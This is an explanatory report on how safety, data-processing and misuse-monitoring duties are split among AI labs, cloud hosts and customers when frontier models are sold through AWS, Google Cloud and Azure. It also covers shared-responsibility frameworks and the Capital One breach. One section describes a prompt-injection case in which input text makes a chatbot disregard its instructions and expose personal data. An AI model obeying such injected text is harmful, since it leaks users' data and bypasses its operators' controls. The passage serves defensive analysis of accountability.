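# Dividing safety responsibility when frontier AI models are served through third-party clouds

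## Who takes part when a cloud company serves a lab's model

Companies that train large AI models sell access to them directly, through their own websites and programming interfaces, and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where many businesses already keep their data and run their software. By December 2026, all three platforms offered models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, although OpenAI's arrived on Google's only in October, as a private preview for selected customers.

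When a lab sells its model through a cloud company, it is less clear who is responsible for watching for misuse, keeping records, cutting off abusive accounts and guarding the model against theft than when one company does everything. The answer depends on which product the customer bought, and product names give little indication of it.

### The parties and some terms

The lab is the company that trained and owns the model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The host is the cloud company whose platform offers the model: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. The customer is the organisation that holds the cloud account and calls the model, such as a bank or a software firm. The end users are the people who type into, say, the bank's chat window. They usually don't deal with the lab or the host, and may not know which model answers them.

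The lab owns the model's weights, a very large file of numbers. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so safeguarding them is a security problem of its own. Inference means running the trained model on a prompt to produce an output. Separate, smaller automated systems called classifiers score prompts and outputs for signs of misuse.

Under zero data retention, nobody stores the prompts and outputs once the service has answered the request. A data processor handles data on the customer's behalf and owes the customer legal duties for that handling. Large organisations often list their processors in contracts with their own clients, so adding one can require a long round of approvals. InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* quotes an engineering manager at a large enterprise who says that sticking to vendors already on that list is how to avoid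 dismissal and lawsuits. Much of the appeal of buying a model from an existing cloud company is that the company is already on the list.

A lab's model can be sold through a host in two ways. In a host-operated service, the host runs the model and processes the prompts. In a lab-operated service, the lab runs the model, and the host supplies some combination of sign-in, billing and hardware.

### One request, from the application to the answer

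Suppose an insurer builds a claims assistant on Claude, Anthropic's model, and buys access through AWS. When a policyholder types a question, the insurer's application combines it with its own instructions, and perhaps some pages from the claim file, to form the prompt. The insurer controls everything up to this point. It knows who the policyholder is, while the companies that handle the prompt after it generally see only an account that belongs to an insurer.

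The application signs the request with credentials from the insurer's AWS account and sends it to an AWS address. AWS checks the signature and whether the insurer's administrators have allowed the application to call the model. These steps are nearly the same whether the insurer uses Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models from many makers, or Claude Platform on AWS, through which Anthropic sells its own full interface to AWS account holders.

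On Bedrock, AWS then operates the inference systems, sets quotas on the insurer's requests and returns the answer. The insurer needs no account with Anthropic. Claude Platform on AWS instead passes the request to Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, an AWS gateway obtains a signed token that identifies the caller and forwards it with the request to Anthropic, which applies its own rate limits and runs the model. The reply includes one identification number for enquiries to AWS support and another for enquiries to Anthropic.

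Classifiers run close to the time of inference, and the operator of the service generally acts on their results. Microsoft evaluates prompts and outputs in real time for the models it operates, and its own employees carry out any human review, which means reading stored prompts and outputs. Where Anthropic operates Claude inside Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic's safety systems flag content for Anthropic to review, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. For certain OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps the traffic that classifiers flag and runs automated checks on it, according to OpenAI.

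Finally, AWS bills the insurer under both products. AWS can also record each call in CloudTrail, its audit log, but on Claude Platform on AWS the customer must turn this on for inference and pay extra for it. Anthropic's console for the same product lists the time, model and size of each request, but not the prompt or response.

### The arrangements compared

Google sells Claude under a similar pair of arrangements, which it labels "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed". Microsoft sells Claude through Foundry, Azure's catalogue of AI models, in two versions that differ in whose hardware the model runs on. The table compares these arrangements with direct sale and with the OpenAI models that AWS and Microsoft sell.

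| Arrangement | Who runs inference | Data processor for prompts and outputs | Who bills | Who sets rate limits | Whose compliance certificates apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct sale by the lab** | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab's |
| **Host-operated:** Claude and OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS's |
| **Host-operated:** Claude on Google Cloud, "Google managed" | Google | Google | Google | Google | Google's |
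| **Host-operated:** OpenAI models sold by Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Azure's |
| **Lab-operated:** Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic (AWS lists itself too) | AWS | Anthropic | Not AWS's |
| **Lab-operated:** Claude on Google Cloud, "Anthropic managed" | Anthropic | Anthropic | Google | Anthropic (inferred) | Anthropic's (inferred) |
| **Lab-operated:** Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic, on Azure hardware | Anthropic | Microsoft | Handled through Azure | Anthropic's (inferred) |
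| **Lab-operated:** Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic, on its own infrastructure | Anthropic | Microsoft | Handled through Azure | Anthropic's (inferred) |

The cells marked "inferred" are based on who operates the service, so a buyer would want them confirmed in writing. AWS is the clearest of the hosts about certificates, warning in its own comparison of the two products that Claude Platform on AWS falls outside its standard compliance programmes, certifications and audit reports, and that customers must do their own due diligence. A hospital or a government contractor could easily miss this, because the login and the invoice both come from AWS. Anthropic likewise advises organisations that need FedRAMP High, the US government's clearance for its more sensitive unclassified cloud work, to use Bedrock.

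AWS and Anthropic differ on who the data processor is for Claude Platform on AWS. AWS lists both companies. Anthropic lists only itself for prompts and outputs, and describes AWS as handling billing and identity data. Both may well be describing the same flow of data and classifying the companies' roles differently, but the difference matters to a customer writing a privacy notice.

On Google Cloud, Google has more control over the version of Claude it operates itself than over the Anthropic-managed version, in which customers use their Google credentials and Google's marketplace billing to reach Anthropic's own platform. In the Google-operated version, Google invoices the customer, manages quotas and governs data handling, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Google also sets the dates on which it retires each Claude model, and these can differ from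 the dates on Anthropic's own service. On paper, a lab that wanted an old model off the market would therefore need its host to act as well. Foundry instead follows Anthropic's schedule. Larbi and Nardini (2026), writing for Google Cloud, say that Google provides the infrastructure and the "compliance posture" while Claude provides the reasoning. Google Cloud describes processing in the Google-operated version as "in-boundary", in contrast to the Anthropic-managed version.

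The roles are hardest to separate in the Foundry rows. Anthropic runs the model, but a customer who hits a rate limit requests a higher one through the Azure portal or Azure support. "Bills" here means that Microsoft puts the charge on its invoice. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported from Microsoft's documentation that Anthropic remains the seller as well as the operator.

The available models and features also differ. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2, its newest listed model, on Claude Platform on AWS and in the Anthropic-hosted version of Foundry, while the newest model on the Google-managed list is Fable 5.1. Bedrock receives new Claude features on Amazon's release schedule. In July 2026, OpenAI's models on Bedrock lacked several tools that OpenAI offered directly, including computer use (the model operating a screen and mouse) and a tool for running shell commands. A host-operated copy of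 a model can therefore have fewer ways to act on the world than the version the lab sells itself.

### Where OpenAI's models on Azure fit, and why "runs on Azure" settles little

Microsoft sells OpenAI models as a host-operated service and calls them "Azure Direct Models". OpenAI built the models but has no part in handling requests. Microsoft hosts them in its own Azure environment, where they do not interact with any service OpenAI operates, and it does not make customers' prompts or outputs available to OpenAI. Microsoft's data protection terms govern the processing, and Azure's compliance offerings apply.

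Claude is in the same catalogue, with the same sign-in and bill, but the roles are reversed. When Claude became generally available in Foundry, Microsoft announced that it was "hosted on Azure" and that Anthropic operates the inference, acts as data processor and provides the service-level agreement, the promise about uptime. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* describes the same division in a heading: "Run Claude in Azure, operated by Anthropic". "Runs on Azure" is therefore true of both labs' models, but it identifies only the owner of the machines, not who runs the software on them, who may read a flagged prompt or who owes the customer duties for its data.

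InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) collected reactions from practitioners. One had a client, a large Dutch bank, that did not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry. Another expected German companies to approve OpenAI's models on Azure much more easily, because Microsoft operates those itself. These comments, from LinkedIn and Reddit, suggest that experienced buyers consider who operates a model when deciding whether to approve it, but they mix that concern with a separate complaint that Microsoft offered no European data zone for Claude.

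In the version hosted on Azure, Anthropic stores retained content, including anything its safety systems have flagged, on Azure infrastructure. But it keeps the classifier scores, identifiers and billing data on its own systems outside Azure.

Anthropic has operated Claude Platform on AWS throughout, though the underlying hardware has changed. At launch, Anthropic told customers in *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* that processing happened outside the AWS boundary. For workspaces (the units into which customers divide their projects) created since 18 September 2026, Anthropic uses AWS infrastructure to run the model and store content. For older workspaces, it may still use other infrastructure.

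Microsoft also has two other arrangements. For some other models in its catalogue, which customers reach through what it calls serverless deployment, Microsoft is the data processor even though another company made the model. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word and Outlook, Anthropic is a sub-processor, meaning it handles data on Microsoft's behalf, as Berry (2026) explained in *Data Risks* in January. The data still goes to Anthropic's data centres, which Berry says are mostly within Amazon's and Google's clouds. A Microsoft customer can therefore use Claude under Microsoft's data protection terms in one product and under Anthropic's responsibility in another.

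It is still unclear who operates the service that provides OpenAI's models on Google Cloud. *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Google Cloud processes the model requests from developers' coding tools, and that zero data retention was still only planned. That suggests a host-operated service. But *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (Digital Matters, 2026), a post on a small technology blog, noted that neither company had named the party that operates the serving systems day to day. Google described dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure behind isolated gateways, but the Azure case shows that this is weak evidence of who operates the service. The table therefore omits this arrangement.

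### How the models spread across the clouds

Until the spring of 2026, Microsoft held the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, so a company that wanted them from a large cloud provider went to Azure. Claude was already on Bedrock, and InfoQ quoted one commenter who credited much of Anthropic's revenue growth to OpenAI's absence from AWS.

Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement on 27 April 2026. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may serve all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's products still ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share, while OpenAI will keep paying one to Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its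 exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reported that Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the news.

Within weeks, by early June 2026, AWS had made GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and the coding agent Codex generally available on Bedrock at the same prices OpenAI charged directly. InfoQ put the number of organisations already using Bedrock at more than 100,000, and these could now call OpenAI's models without a new supplier or a new bill. On 3 June GPT-5.4 also became available in AWS GovCloud (US-West), one of Amazon's cloud regions for government work. On 1 December 2026 OpenAI claimed that, in less than six months on Bedrock, its models had grown faster there than any other provider's. It also gave eligible AWS customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, one of its models for cyber defence, so the models sold through hosts now include some whose misuse could do serious damage.

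Anthropic, meanwhile, had announced a partnership with Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA in November 2025, and by July 2026 Claude was generally available in Microsoft's Foundry on Azure hardware. On 21 October 2026, OpenAI and Google Cloud announced that OpenAI's models would join Google's catalogue, with general availability due "in the coming weeks". *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (Fried, 2026) pointed out that this would let OpenAI reach the customers of all three major US cloud providers. That same week, *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) announced the general availability of an Anthropic-managed version of Claude alongside the Google-managed one.

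Buying models through a cloud company appeals to customers because they have often already committed to spending a certain amount with that company over several years, and purchases of Claude or GPT count towards it. They also keep the access controls and audit tools they know. This matters for safety work because one lab now reaches its customers through several channels at once and has different powers in each.

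### Knowledge, sight and power in different hands

Anyone trying to stop misuse of a model needs to know what it can do, which tricks defeat its safeguards, and what an attempt to build something dangerous with it looks like. They also need to see the traffic and be able to slow down or close the account. A lab that sells directly has all of this, but it may not know who the end users are, even if the customer does.

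Knowledge of the model, control of the account and access to the traffic are most widely separated when OpenAI's models are served on Bedrock. OpenAI knows how the model behaves, but AWS controls the account and does not share prompts or outputs with OpenAI under either the default retention setting or the setting that stores nothing. According to OpenAI, the design also has "zero operator access", meaning that AWS's operators have no technical means of signing in to the underlying machines or reading customers' data. The exception is images that appear to show child sexual abuse, which AWS may move elsewhere and review. Automated systems examine the traffic, but a pattern that an OpenAI specialist would recognise at once could still pass through Bedrock without any specialist seeing it.

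Microsoft's sale of OpenAI models is a milder case. Microsoft handles both the traffic and the customer's account, and its employees can read what its monitoring flags, but they did not train the model.

When a lab operates the service itself, the company that knows the model also sees how customers use it, but the power to act is divided. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the model, sets the rate limits and requires each customer to accept its usage policy, which sets out what they may use the service for. It also asks at sign-up for the organisation's name, country and intended use. However, AWS issues the access keys, and the customer's administrators decide through AWS which people and programs may use them. If someone steals a key, Anthropic may be the first to notice strange prompts, but the customer and AWS have the means to find and revoke it.

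Only the customer is likely to know which end user sent a given prompt. Anthropic recommends that customers of the Google-managed service keep at least the last 30 days of logs so that they can investigate possible misuse. Under zero data retention, those logs may be the only readable record of what happened, and they belong to the customer, whose users or stolen credentials may be the source of the misuse.

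## Shared-responsibility frameworks and what they assign

Cloud companies faced a simpler version of this problem long before they sold AI models. When a business moves its software from its own server room to rented machines, two organisations control parts of the same system, and each may assume that the other is handling a given task. The industry responded with shared-responsibility frameworks, documents that assign each security task to the provider, the customer or both. Several organisations have since written versions for AI, which are fairly clear about who protects an AI system from attackers but much less clear about who must act when the customer misuses it.

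### The original division between cloud and customer

AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* makes AWS responsible for "security of the cloud", which means protecting the infrastructure that runs its services. The customer is responsible for "security in the cloud", and how much that covers depends on which service the customer uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how this division usually works in practice. The provider guards the buildings, patches the firmware, runs the firewalls and keeps customers' workloads separate. The customer protects the data its software produces, trains its staff and decides who may log in.

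The provider takes on more responsibility as the customer buys more of the finished product. A company with its own data centre owns the whole stack, according to Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud*. If the company rents bare machines (infrastructure as a service), it is still responsible for the operating system, network controls, applications and data. On a managed platform (platform as a service), the provider also takes over the operating system, according to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, and the customer keeps responsibility for its applications and data. With a finished application such as Microsoft 365 (software as a service), the customer secures little beyond its data and the way its people use the product.

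AWS handles incidents that affect the managed Bedrock service itself, while customers control their content and security settings, according to AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*. Securosis, a security research firm, accepted that data retention on Bedrock was now the customer's setting to manage, but complained that AWS introduced the change without warning, through an account-wide switch.

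All three large hosts use some form of this division. Google calls its version "shared fate", meaning that it also tries to make the customer's starting configuration secure (Lu, 2025, *Compute Monitoring*). The division works well when there are two parties and each can inspect its own part. A lab whose model runs on a host's platform is a third party, and it may have no access to the running copy of its model.

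### Microsoft's three layers

Microsoft extends the cloud division of responsibility to AI with three layers. The platform layer contains the model, the infrastructure that runs it, and a safety system that filters harmful prompts and outputs. The application layer is the software people use, including its plugins and connections to company data. The usage layer covers what people do with the application, including access rights, staff training and acceptable-use policies. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, although a provider may leave some controls for the customer to set.

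A customer that runs its own model on Azure machines secures the model, the data and the application. On its managed AI platform, Microsoft secures the platform services and shares responsibility with the customer for model design, tuning and integration. For a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for the full application, including the model's life cycle and the safety systems. Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished products, which require the least expertise.

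This scheme assigns duties either to "you" or to Microsoft or another AI provider, with no separate role for the lab. For the OpenAI models that Microsoft operates, it correctly identifies who runs the service but gives no duties to OpenAI, which knows the models' weak points. For Claude in Foundry, Microsoft's own rule would make Anthropic responsible for the platform layer's safety system, because Anthropic operates the inference. Microsoft's diagram doesn't show this, because it splits the work between Microsoft and the customer. Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI* warns more directly that the company supplying the infrastructure may not have built the model.

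### The Cloud Security Alliance's five roles

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security standards, does give the lab a separate role in its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025). The matrix came out in July 2025 as a spreadsheet of 243 control objectives, which are protections an organisation should have in place, grouped into 18 domains. The current version, 1.1, has 247. According to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026), 13 of these are in the Model Security domain, which covers the protection of weights as well as threats such as prompt injection and unauthorised access to the model. A companion questionnaire of 320 questions lets a company assess itself or a supplier.

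The alliance defines five roles and publishes separate guidance for each:

- The model provider develops, trains and distributes the model.
- The cloud service provider supplies the underlying infrastructure.
- The orchestrated service provider offers a platform that integrates and governs models for business use.
- The application provider builds the product that end users see.
- The AI customer consumes any of these services.

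On Bedrock, OpenAI is the model provider. AWS seems to hold two roles because it supplies the infrastructure and runs the model platform. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* include audit policies for deployment infrastructure, scaling and APIs, all of which AWS manages on Bedrock. With Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic would take over the platform role. Because the matrix assigns roles by activity, it can describe both arrangements, provided that someone works out which company holds which role.

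A company can submit its self-assessment to the alliance's public registry or go further and obtain a third-party audit. A buyer could learn something from either about how well a host or lab protects its systems. Bregkou reports that 85 of the matrix's 247 controls have no counterpart in the EU AI Act, mainly because the Act does not prescribe infrastructure security.

The matrix focuses less on misuse by paying customers. The risks Bregkou puts first include data poisoning, model manipulation and leaks of sensitive data, and most threaten the organisation that runs or uses the system. The Cloud Security Alliance is adding an annex on catastrophic risks, including loss of human oversight and other large-scale, irreversible harm, but its rollout continues until December 2027.

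### One accountable party for each activity

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, addresses who is responsible for what more directly than Microsoft or the alliance does. Its governing board approved the group's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) on 26 May. The reviewers included employees of Anthropic, Amazon and Google, though the coalition notes that the text does not necessarily represent its members' views. The coalition also noted that AWS had not yet published a shared-responsibility model specifically for AI.

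The framework divides an AI system into five layers:

- AI Business and Usage: the deploying organisation's policies, staff training and compliance with the rules of its industry.
- AI Information: the data that goes into the system and the rules on who may use it.
- AI Application: the product built on the model, with its safety checks and connections to other software.
- AI Platform: the services and machines that run the model.
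- AI Model Provider: the training of the model, its testing and the documentation of its weaknesses.

The central rule of the Coalition for Secure AI's framework is that there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity". When it released the framework, the coalition (2026) said it wanted to end the routine in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its tenant and the application team blames the model. Under this rule, other parties may still do much of the work, but nobody has to argue afterwards about who was supposed to make sure it was done.

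The tables label each party "responsible", "accountable", "support" or "not involved". In the usual management sense, the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for the result. The rows below are the most relevant to models sold through a host. They omit the column for agent software suppliers, who are labeled "support" in every row shown.

| Task | Lab | Host | Application developer | Organisation using the system |
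|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model safety and security systems | Accountable | Support | Support | Not involved |
| Content filtering and moderation | Accountable | Support | Support | Responsible |
| Model accountability and auditability | Accountable | Support | Responsible | Support |
| Computing infrastructure | Support | Accountable | Support | Not involved |
| Identity and access management | Not involved | Responsible | Support | Accountable |
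| Usage policy and administrative controls | Not involved | Support | Responsible | Accountable |

The lab therefore answers for the model's safety systems and for content filtering, and the host answers for the machines. But the table labels no party "responsible" for the safety systems, so it doesn't show who operates them day to day. Elsewhere, the Coalition for Secure AI describes a separate "AI model serving" role, whose holder runs the model, enforces access policies and monitors outputs. That describes AWS's work on Bedrock well, but the tables have no column for the role.

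### A prompt injection, traced through the layers

The coalition's worked example is a prompt injection, an attack that uses input text to make a model disregard its instructions. The attack gets past a customer-service chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database.

The Coalition for Secure AI holds each party accountable for a different part of the failure. The lab is accountable for how susceptible the base model is to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses. The host is accountable for isolating tenants from one another, which limits how far the damage can spread. The application developer should have checked the inputs and restricted the chatbot's access so that it could not reach the personal data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot should have classified the data, decided what the chatbot was allowed to see and prepared for incidents.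 A further table assigns accountability for each kind of prompt. On a managed platform, the customer is accountable for the user's input and the application's standing instructions, while the lab is accountable for the guardrails built into the model.

This is a useful way to run an investigation because each party can examine its own controls and the repairs can proceed in parallel. If the insurer from the earlier example suffered such an attack on its claims assistant, it could use the list to decide what to ask AWS, what to ask the lab and what to fix itself.

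The example relies on everyone wanting the attack to stop, and the coalition's other cases are similar. In one, Air Canada had to pay a passenger after its chatbot misstated the airline's policy on bereavement fares. In another, a car dealership's chatbot agreed to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. In all of them, the organisation that deployed the chatbot was careless or unlucky but wasn't trying to do harm.

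### The same tables when the customer is the attacker

Suppose a criminal group opens an AWS account in the name of a shell company and uses an OpenAI model on Bedrock to write malware and the phishing emails that deliver it. The stated scope of the Coalition for Secure AI's framework excludes content-safety problems such as the generation of malware and phishing. But the framework's tables have rows for filtering and model safety, and a company looking for a ready-made division of duties might well apply them here.

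The criminals are both the application developer and the organisation using the system, so they are responsible for carrying out content filtering and for making the model's use auditable. They are also accountable for the usage policy, a task in which OpenAI is "not involved". The coalition presumably meant a company's rules for its own staff, but in that case no row covers the usage policies that labs and hosts impose on their customers.

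AWS could fully meet its accountability for the computing infrastructure while the criminal group kept operating, because the machines would be working properly. Apart from the criminals, that leaves only OpenAI accountable for anything connected with the misuse.

Some of the most useful tasks have no row: checking who the customer is, noticing a pattern across many requests, keeping enough of a record to investigate, and closing the account. On Bedrock, AWS is better placed than OpenAI to do each one. The coalition comes nearest to assigning these tasks when it asks the model-serving role to enforce access policies and lists "platform usage monitoring" among the provider's duties on managed platforms. Neither passage makes a particular company accountable for stopping a customer who breaks the rules.

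### Where the provider is really two companies

The Coalition for Secure AI offers a table comparing finished applications, managed platforms, agent platforms and rented machines. For each type of service, the table divides duties between a "customer" and a single "provider". The coalition names Bedrock as an example of a managed platform, but a customer who buys OpenAI's models there has two providers, Amazon and OpenAI, and the table doesn't distinguish between them.

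The provider's entry is also the same, "Provider-managed", for every layer and every type of service. For rented machines, this contradicts the customer's entry, "Customer-owned", which the coalition defines to mean that the provider offers no default controls.

A more detailed list for managed platforms makes the provider responsible for "basic guardrails" and for the foundation models, though responsibility for the models may vary with their licence. A Bedrock customer could reasonably conclude from this list that AWS maintains the guardrails, but from the table of tasks that OpenAI is responsible for them. Splitting the provider column into labs and hosts would remove much of the confusion, and should not be hard in a later version because the coalition's other tables already separate the two.

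Its treatment of highly autonomous agents also conflicts with the rule of one accountable party. At its two highest levels of autonomy, the agent software supplier and the application developer share accountability for what the agent does.

### Answering for a system without seeing its logs

Even with a better table, the lab would still be accountable for safety systems whose records it may not be able to read. On Bedrock, for example, AWS does not share customers' prompts or outputs with OpenAI.

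A lab can answer for some safeguards on a third-party cloud more easily than others. When a lab trains a model to refuse certain requests, the refusals are part of the weights, so the lab can test them on its own copy and fairly answer for them on any platform. Classifiers are harder to answer for because the evidence of failures is in the host's traffic, so a lab may design one well and still not learn that attackers have found a phrasing it misses. Misuse that becomes visible only over many requests is harder still, since each prompt may look innocent on its own.

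The best reply is that a party can be responsible for work it neither does nor watches. A drinks company, for example, is responsible for what its contract bottler puts in the bottles, and it controls this through specifications, inspections and samples. A lab could require a host, by contract, to run particular classifiers, report how many requests the classifiers flag, install updates within a set number of days and suspend accounts under agreed conditions. It could also open an ordinary customer account with the host and send test prompts. None of this would require the lab to read real customers' prompts.

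The Coalition for Secure AI leaves penalties and liability to contracts and the law, and advises organisations to settle them with their suppliers at the boundary of each layer. Under its implementation plan, organisations add responsibility tables to their supplier contracts and later rehearse incidents with those suppliers. Every assignment of responsibility should also have evidence behind it, such as written policies, system configurations, logs, test results or certificates from outside auditors.

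This does much to show that safeguards are in place and catch known kinds of abuse, but less to uncover kinds that nobody has thought to test for. The evidence the coalition suggests is not aimed at uncovering them either. The minimum for a cloud provider is an independent audit of its security controls, a summary of its penetration tests and its commitments on incident response, none of which measures how well it detects misuse by customers. Logs and monitoring results are one of the coalition's five categories of evidence, but its summary does not list them as primary evidence for any of the five layers. The framework also has the organisation that buys AI services collect this evidence from its suppliers, so a lab that needed evidence from a host would have to negotiate for it separately.

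### Hosts as intermediaries for regulators

Heim and colleagues argue that companies selling large amounts of computing power should have legal duties to help governments oversee advanced AI, much as banks must check their customers and report suspicious payments. Governments otherwise rely largely on what AI companies report about themselves, and a cloud company knows independently who is using its machines and how heavily.

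One proposed framework gives the cloud company four roles. As a securer, it protects weights, data and equipment from theft and attack. As a record keeper, it retains information about customers and their computing use, which can help trace responsibility after an incident. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and some of their claims, such as whether a job is training a model or running one. As an enforcer, it slows, restricts or cuts off service to customers who break the rules.

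Heim and colleagues judge some of these roles more feasible than others. Cloud companies already keep extensive records and can close accounts. Their security is probably good enough against opportunistic attackers if the targets also protect themselves, but not against well-resourced experts. In 2024, cloud companies could not check the details of a customer's code or data, or block a particular model for behaving dangerously, without looking directly at what the customer was running.

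The proposal concerns labs that rent computing power. The paper explicitly places services that offer ready-made models outside its main scope, but says the four roles could help there too. The roles fit fairly well on a host-operated service. The host already controls the account and handles the prompts, so it can run automated checks on content that a company renting out bare machines would never handle. The enforcer role also makes one party responsible for cutting off a customer, which the Coalition for Secure AI's tables do not do.

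Heim and colleagues also warn that a developer could avoid oversight by splitting its work among several cloud companies, so they want standardised reporting that allows checks across providers. The same problem applies to misuse. The criminal group in the earlier example could spread its requests over Bedrock, Azure and a lab's own service, and each company would see only a fraction of the activity.

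### The privacy objection

The US government had started to give cloud companies a small part of this work. Under a 2023 executive order, the Commerce Department proposed that they report when foreign customers trained large models that could aid cyberattacks. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Lu argues that more demanding schemes could violate the US Constitution, particularly if they forced cloud companies to inspect customers' encrypted data.

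Part of the argument rests on the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government but not searches that a company makes for its own reasons. Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse, including one in which a federal appeals court held that Google had not acted as a government agent when it scanned customers' files, because the law required it to report such images if it found them but not to search for them. A law that ordered cloud companies to search content they would otherwise leave alone could make them government agents. Lu expects the courts to treat payment details and usage figures as unprotected, since companies collect them in the ordinary course of business, but argues that encrypted content deserves protection. The courts have not settled that question, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption alone does not create that protection.

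Lu's other argument is about compelled speech under the First Amendment. The government can probably make a company report plain facts, such as the time and size of a training run. Requiring the company to judge whether a customer's model could be used maliciously is more doubtful, because that is partly a matter of opinion. Forcing it to write software that breaks its own encryption would, in Lu's view, probably be unconstitutional. This last claim is more contestable, since other commentators regard such software as purely functional and therefore not speech. Apple and the FBI fought over the question in 2016, but the FBI got into the iPhone in dispute by other means before the court fully resolved it.

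These objections apply to government orders, so they do not prevent a host from screening prompts under its own usage policy. They would matter if a legislature required screening on a service that the host had built to keep its own staff out. Even voluntary screening could lead to a legal dispute if the host gave investigators conversations that its classifiers had flagged but no employee had read. Lu notes that two federal appeals courts have found that investigators went beyond a company's own search when they opened files that its software had flagged but no employee had viewed. Two others have ruled the other way.

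Lu recommends limiting mandatory reports to objective usage figures and customer details, and developing techniques that let customers prove they are following the rules without revealing their data. Lu concedes that regulators who receive less information will be able to do less. This could be a serious limitation for a finished model on a cloud platform, because a customer writing phishing emails may send about as many requests as one writing advertisements, and pay for them in the same way.

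## What past cloud breaches show about divided duties

In each of the four breaches below, at least two organisations shared the job of protecting customers' data, much as the shared-responsibility frameworks recommend. None involved a lab's model, but the public record of the first three is enough to show who owned the safeguard that failed, who noticed, how long the victims waited to hear and, in part, who paid.

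### Capital One and the disputed default

Capital One, a large US bank, kept credit card applications on AWS. In 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied the personal information of about 98 million people in the United States. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity team for EU institutions, dated the theft to 22 and 23 March and counted around 6 million more victims in Canada.

According to *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (Forrest and Sung, 2025), an appeal ruling on her sentence, Thompson ran a script that scanned millions of internet addresses associated with AWS. When she found a vulnerable account, she queried it for security credentials, logged in with them and copied the data they gave her access to. She collected credentials from at least 200 entities and took data from at least 30. She also created new servers in customers' accounts to mine cryptocurrency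 at the customers' expense, and deleted the evidence from their logs.

The vulnerable cloud customers had misconfigured their firewalls, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, in *Former Seattle Tech Worker Indicted on Federal Charges* (2019). Under the usual division of duties, that was the customer's failure. Capital One's federal regulator, the OCC (2020), fined the bank $80 million for not setting up effective risk assessment before it moved major operations to the cloud, and for being slow to fix the problems. The bank's own auditors had found some of the weaknesses, but its board had not held managers accountable for them, according to the National Law Review's *Capital One Settles with Bank Regulator for $80M for Data Breach*.

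The fine concerned the bank's conduct, so it did not settle whether Amazon shared the blame. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren argued that Amazon was partly to blame. They say Thompson used server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending requests that the attacker could not send directly. Their letter to the Federal Trade Commission, quoted in the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, said that Amazon knew or should have known of the weakness and that its competitors had dealt with it years earlier. CIO Dive reported that, according to the letter, Google and Microsoft had mandatory protections against the technique and AWS did not.

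Amazon replied that the forged request was only one of many steps Thompson took after getting in, and that she could have used other methods, according to PubKGroup's *Senators push for FTC probe into Amazon over Capital One*. Amazon blamed the breach on Capital One's errors.

Both sides can be right, since the bank's mistake let Thompson in and a safer default might have stopped her before she got any credentials. She obtained credentials from at least 200 entities, which makes it harder to blame the breach on one bank's carelessness. But she had to scan millions of addresses to find them, so the mistake may not have been common.

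Neither company raised the alarm. Thompson sent private Twitter messages about the theft to a cybersecurity professional, who reported it to the bank. The US Attorney's Office dates the tip to 17 July, nearly four months after the theft. Capital One confirmed the intrusion two days later and announced it on 29 July.

More than 60 lawsuits followed, against both companies. In September 2020 a judge let most of the consumers' claims proceed, including claims against Amazon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can’t Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020). Amazon later asked for judgment without a trial, but the case settled before the court ruled. American Banker's *Capital One settles class action cyber lawsuit for $190 million* reported that Capital One agreed to pay the $190 million, which it had already set aside, and that both companies denied liability. The final order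 in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2022) mentions no payment by Amazon and requires only Capital One to change its security practices.

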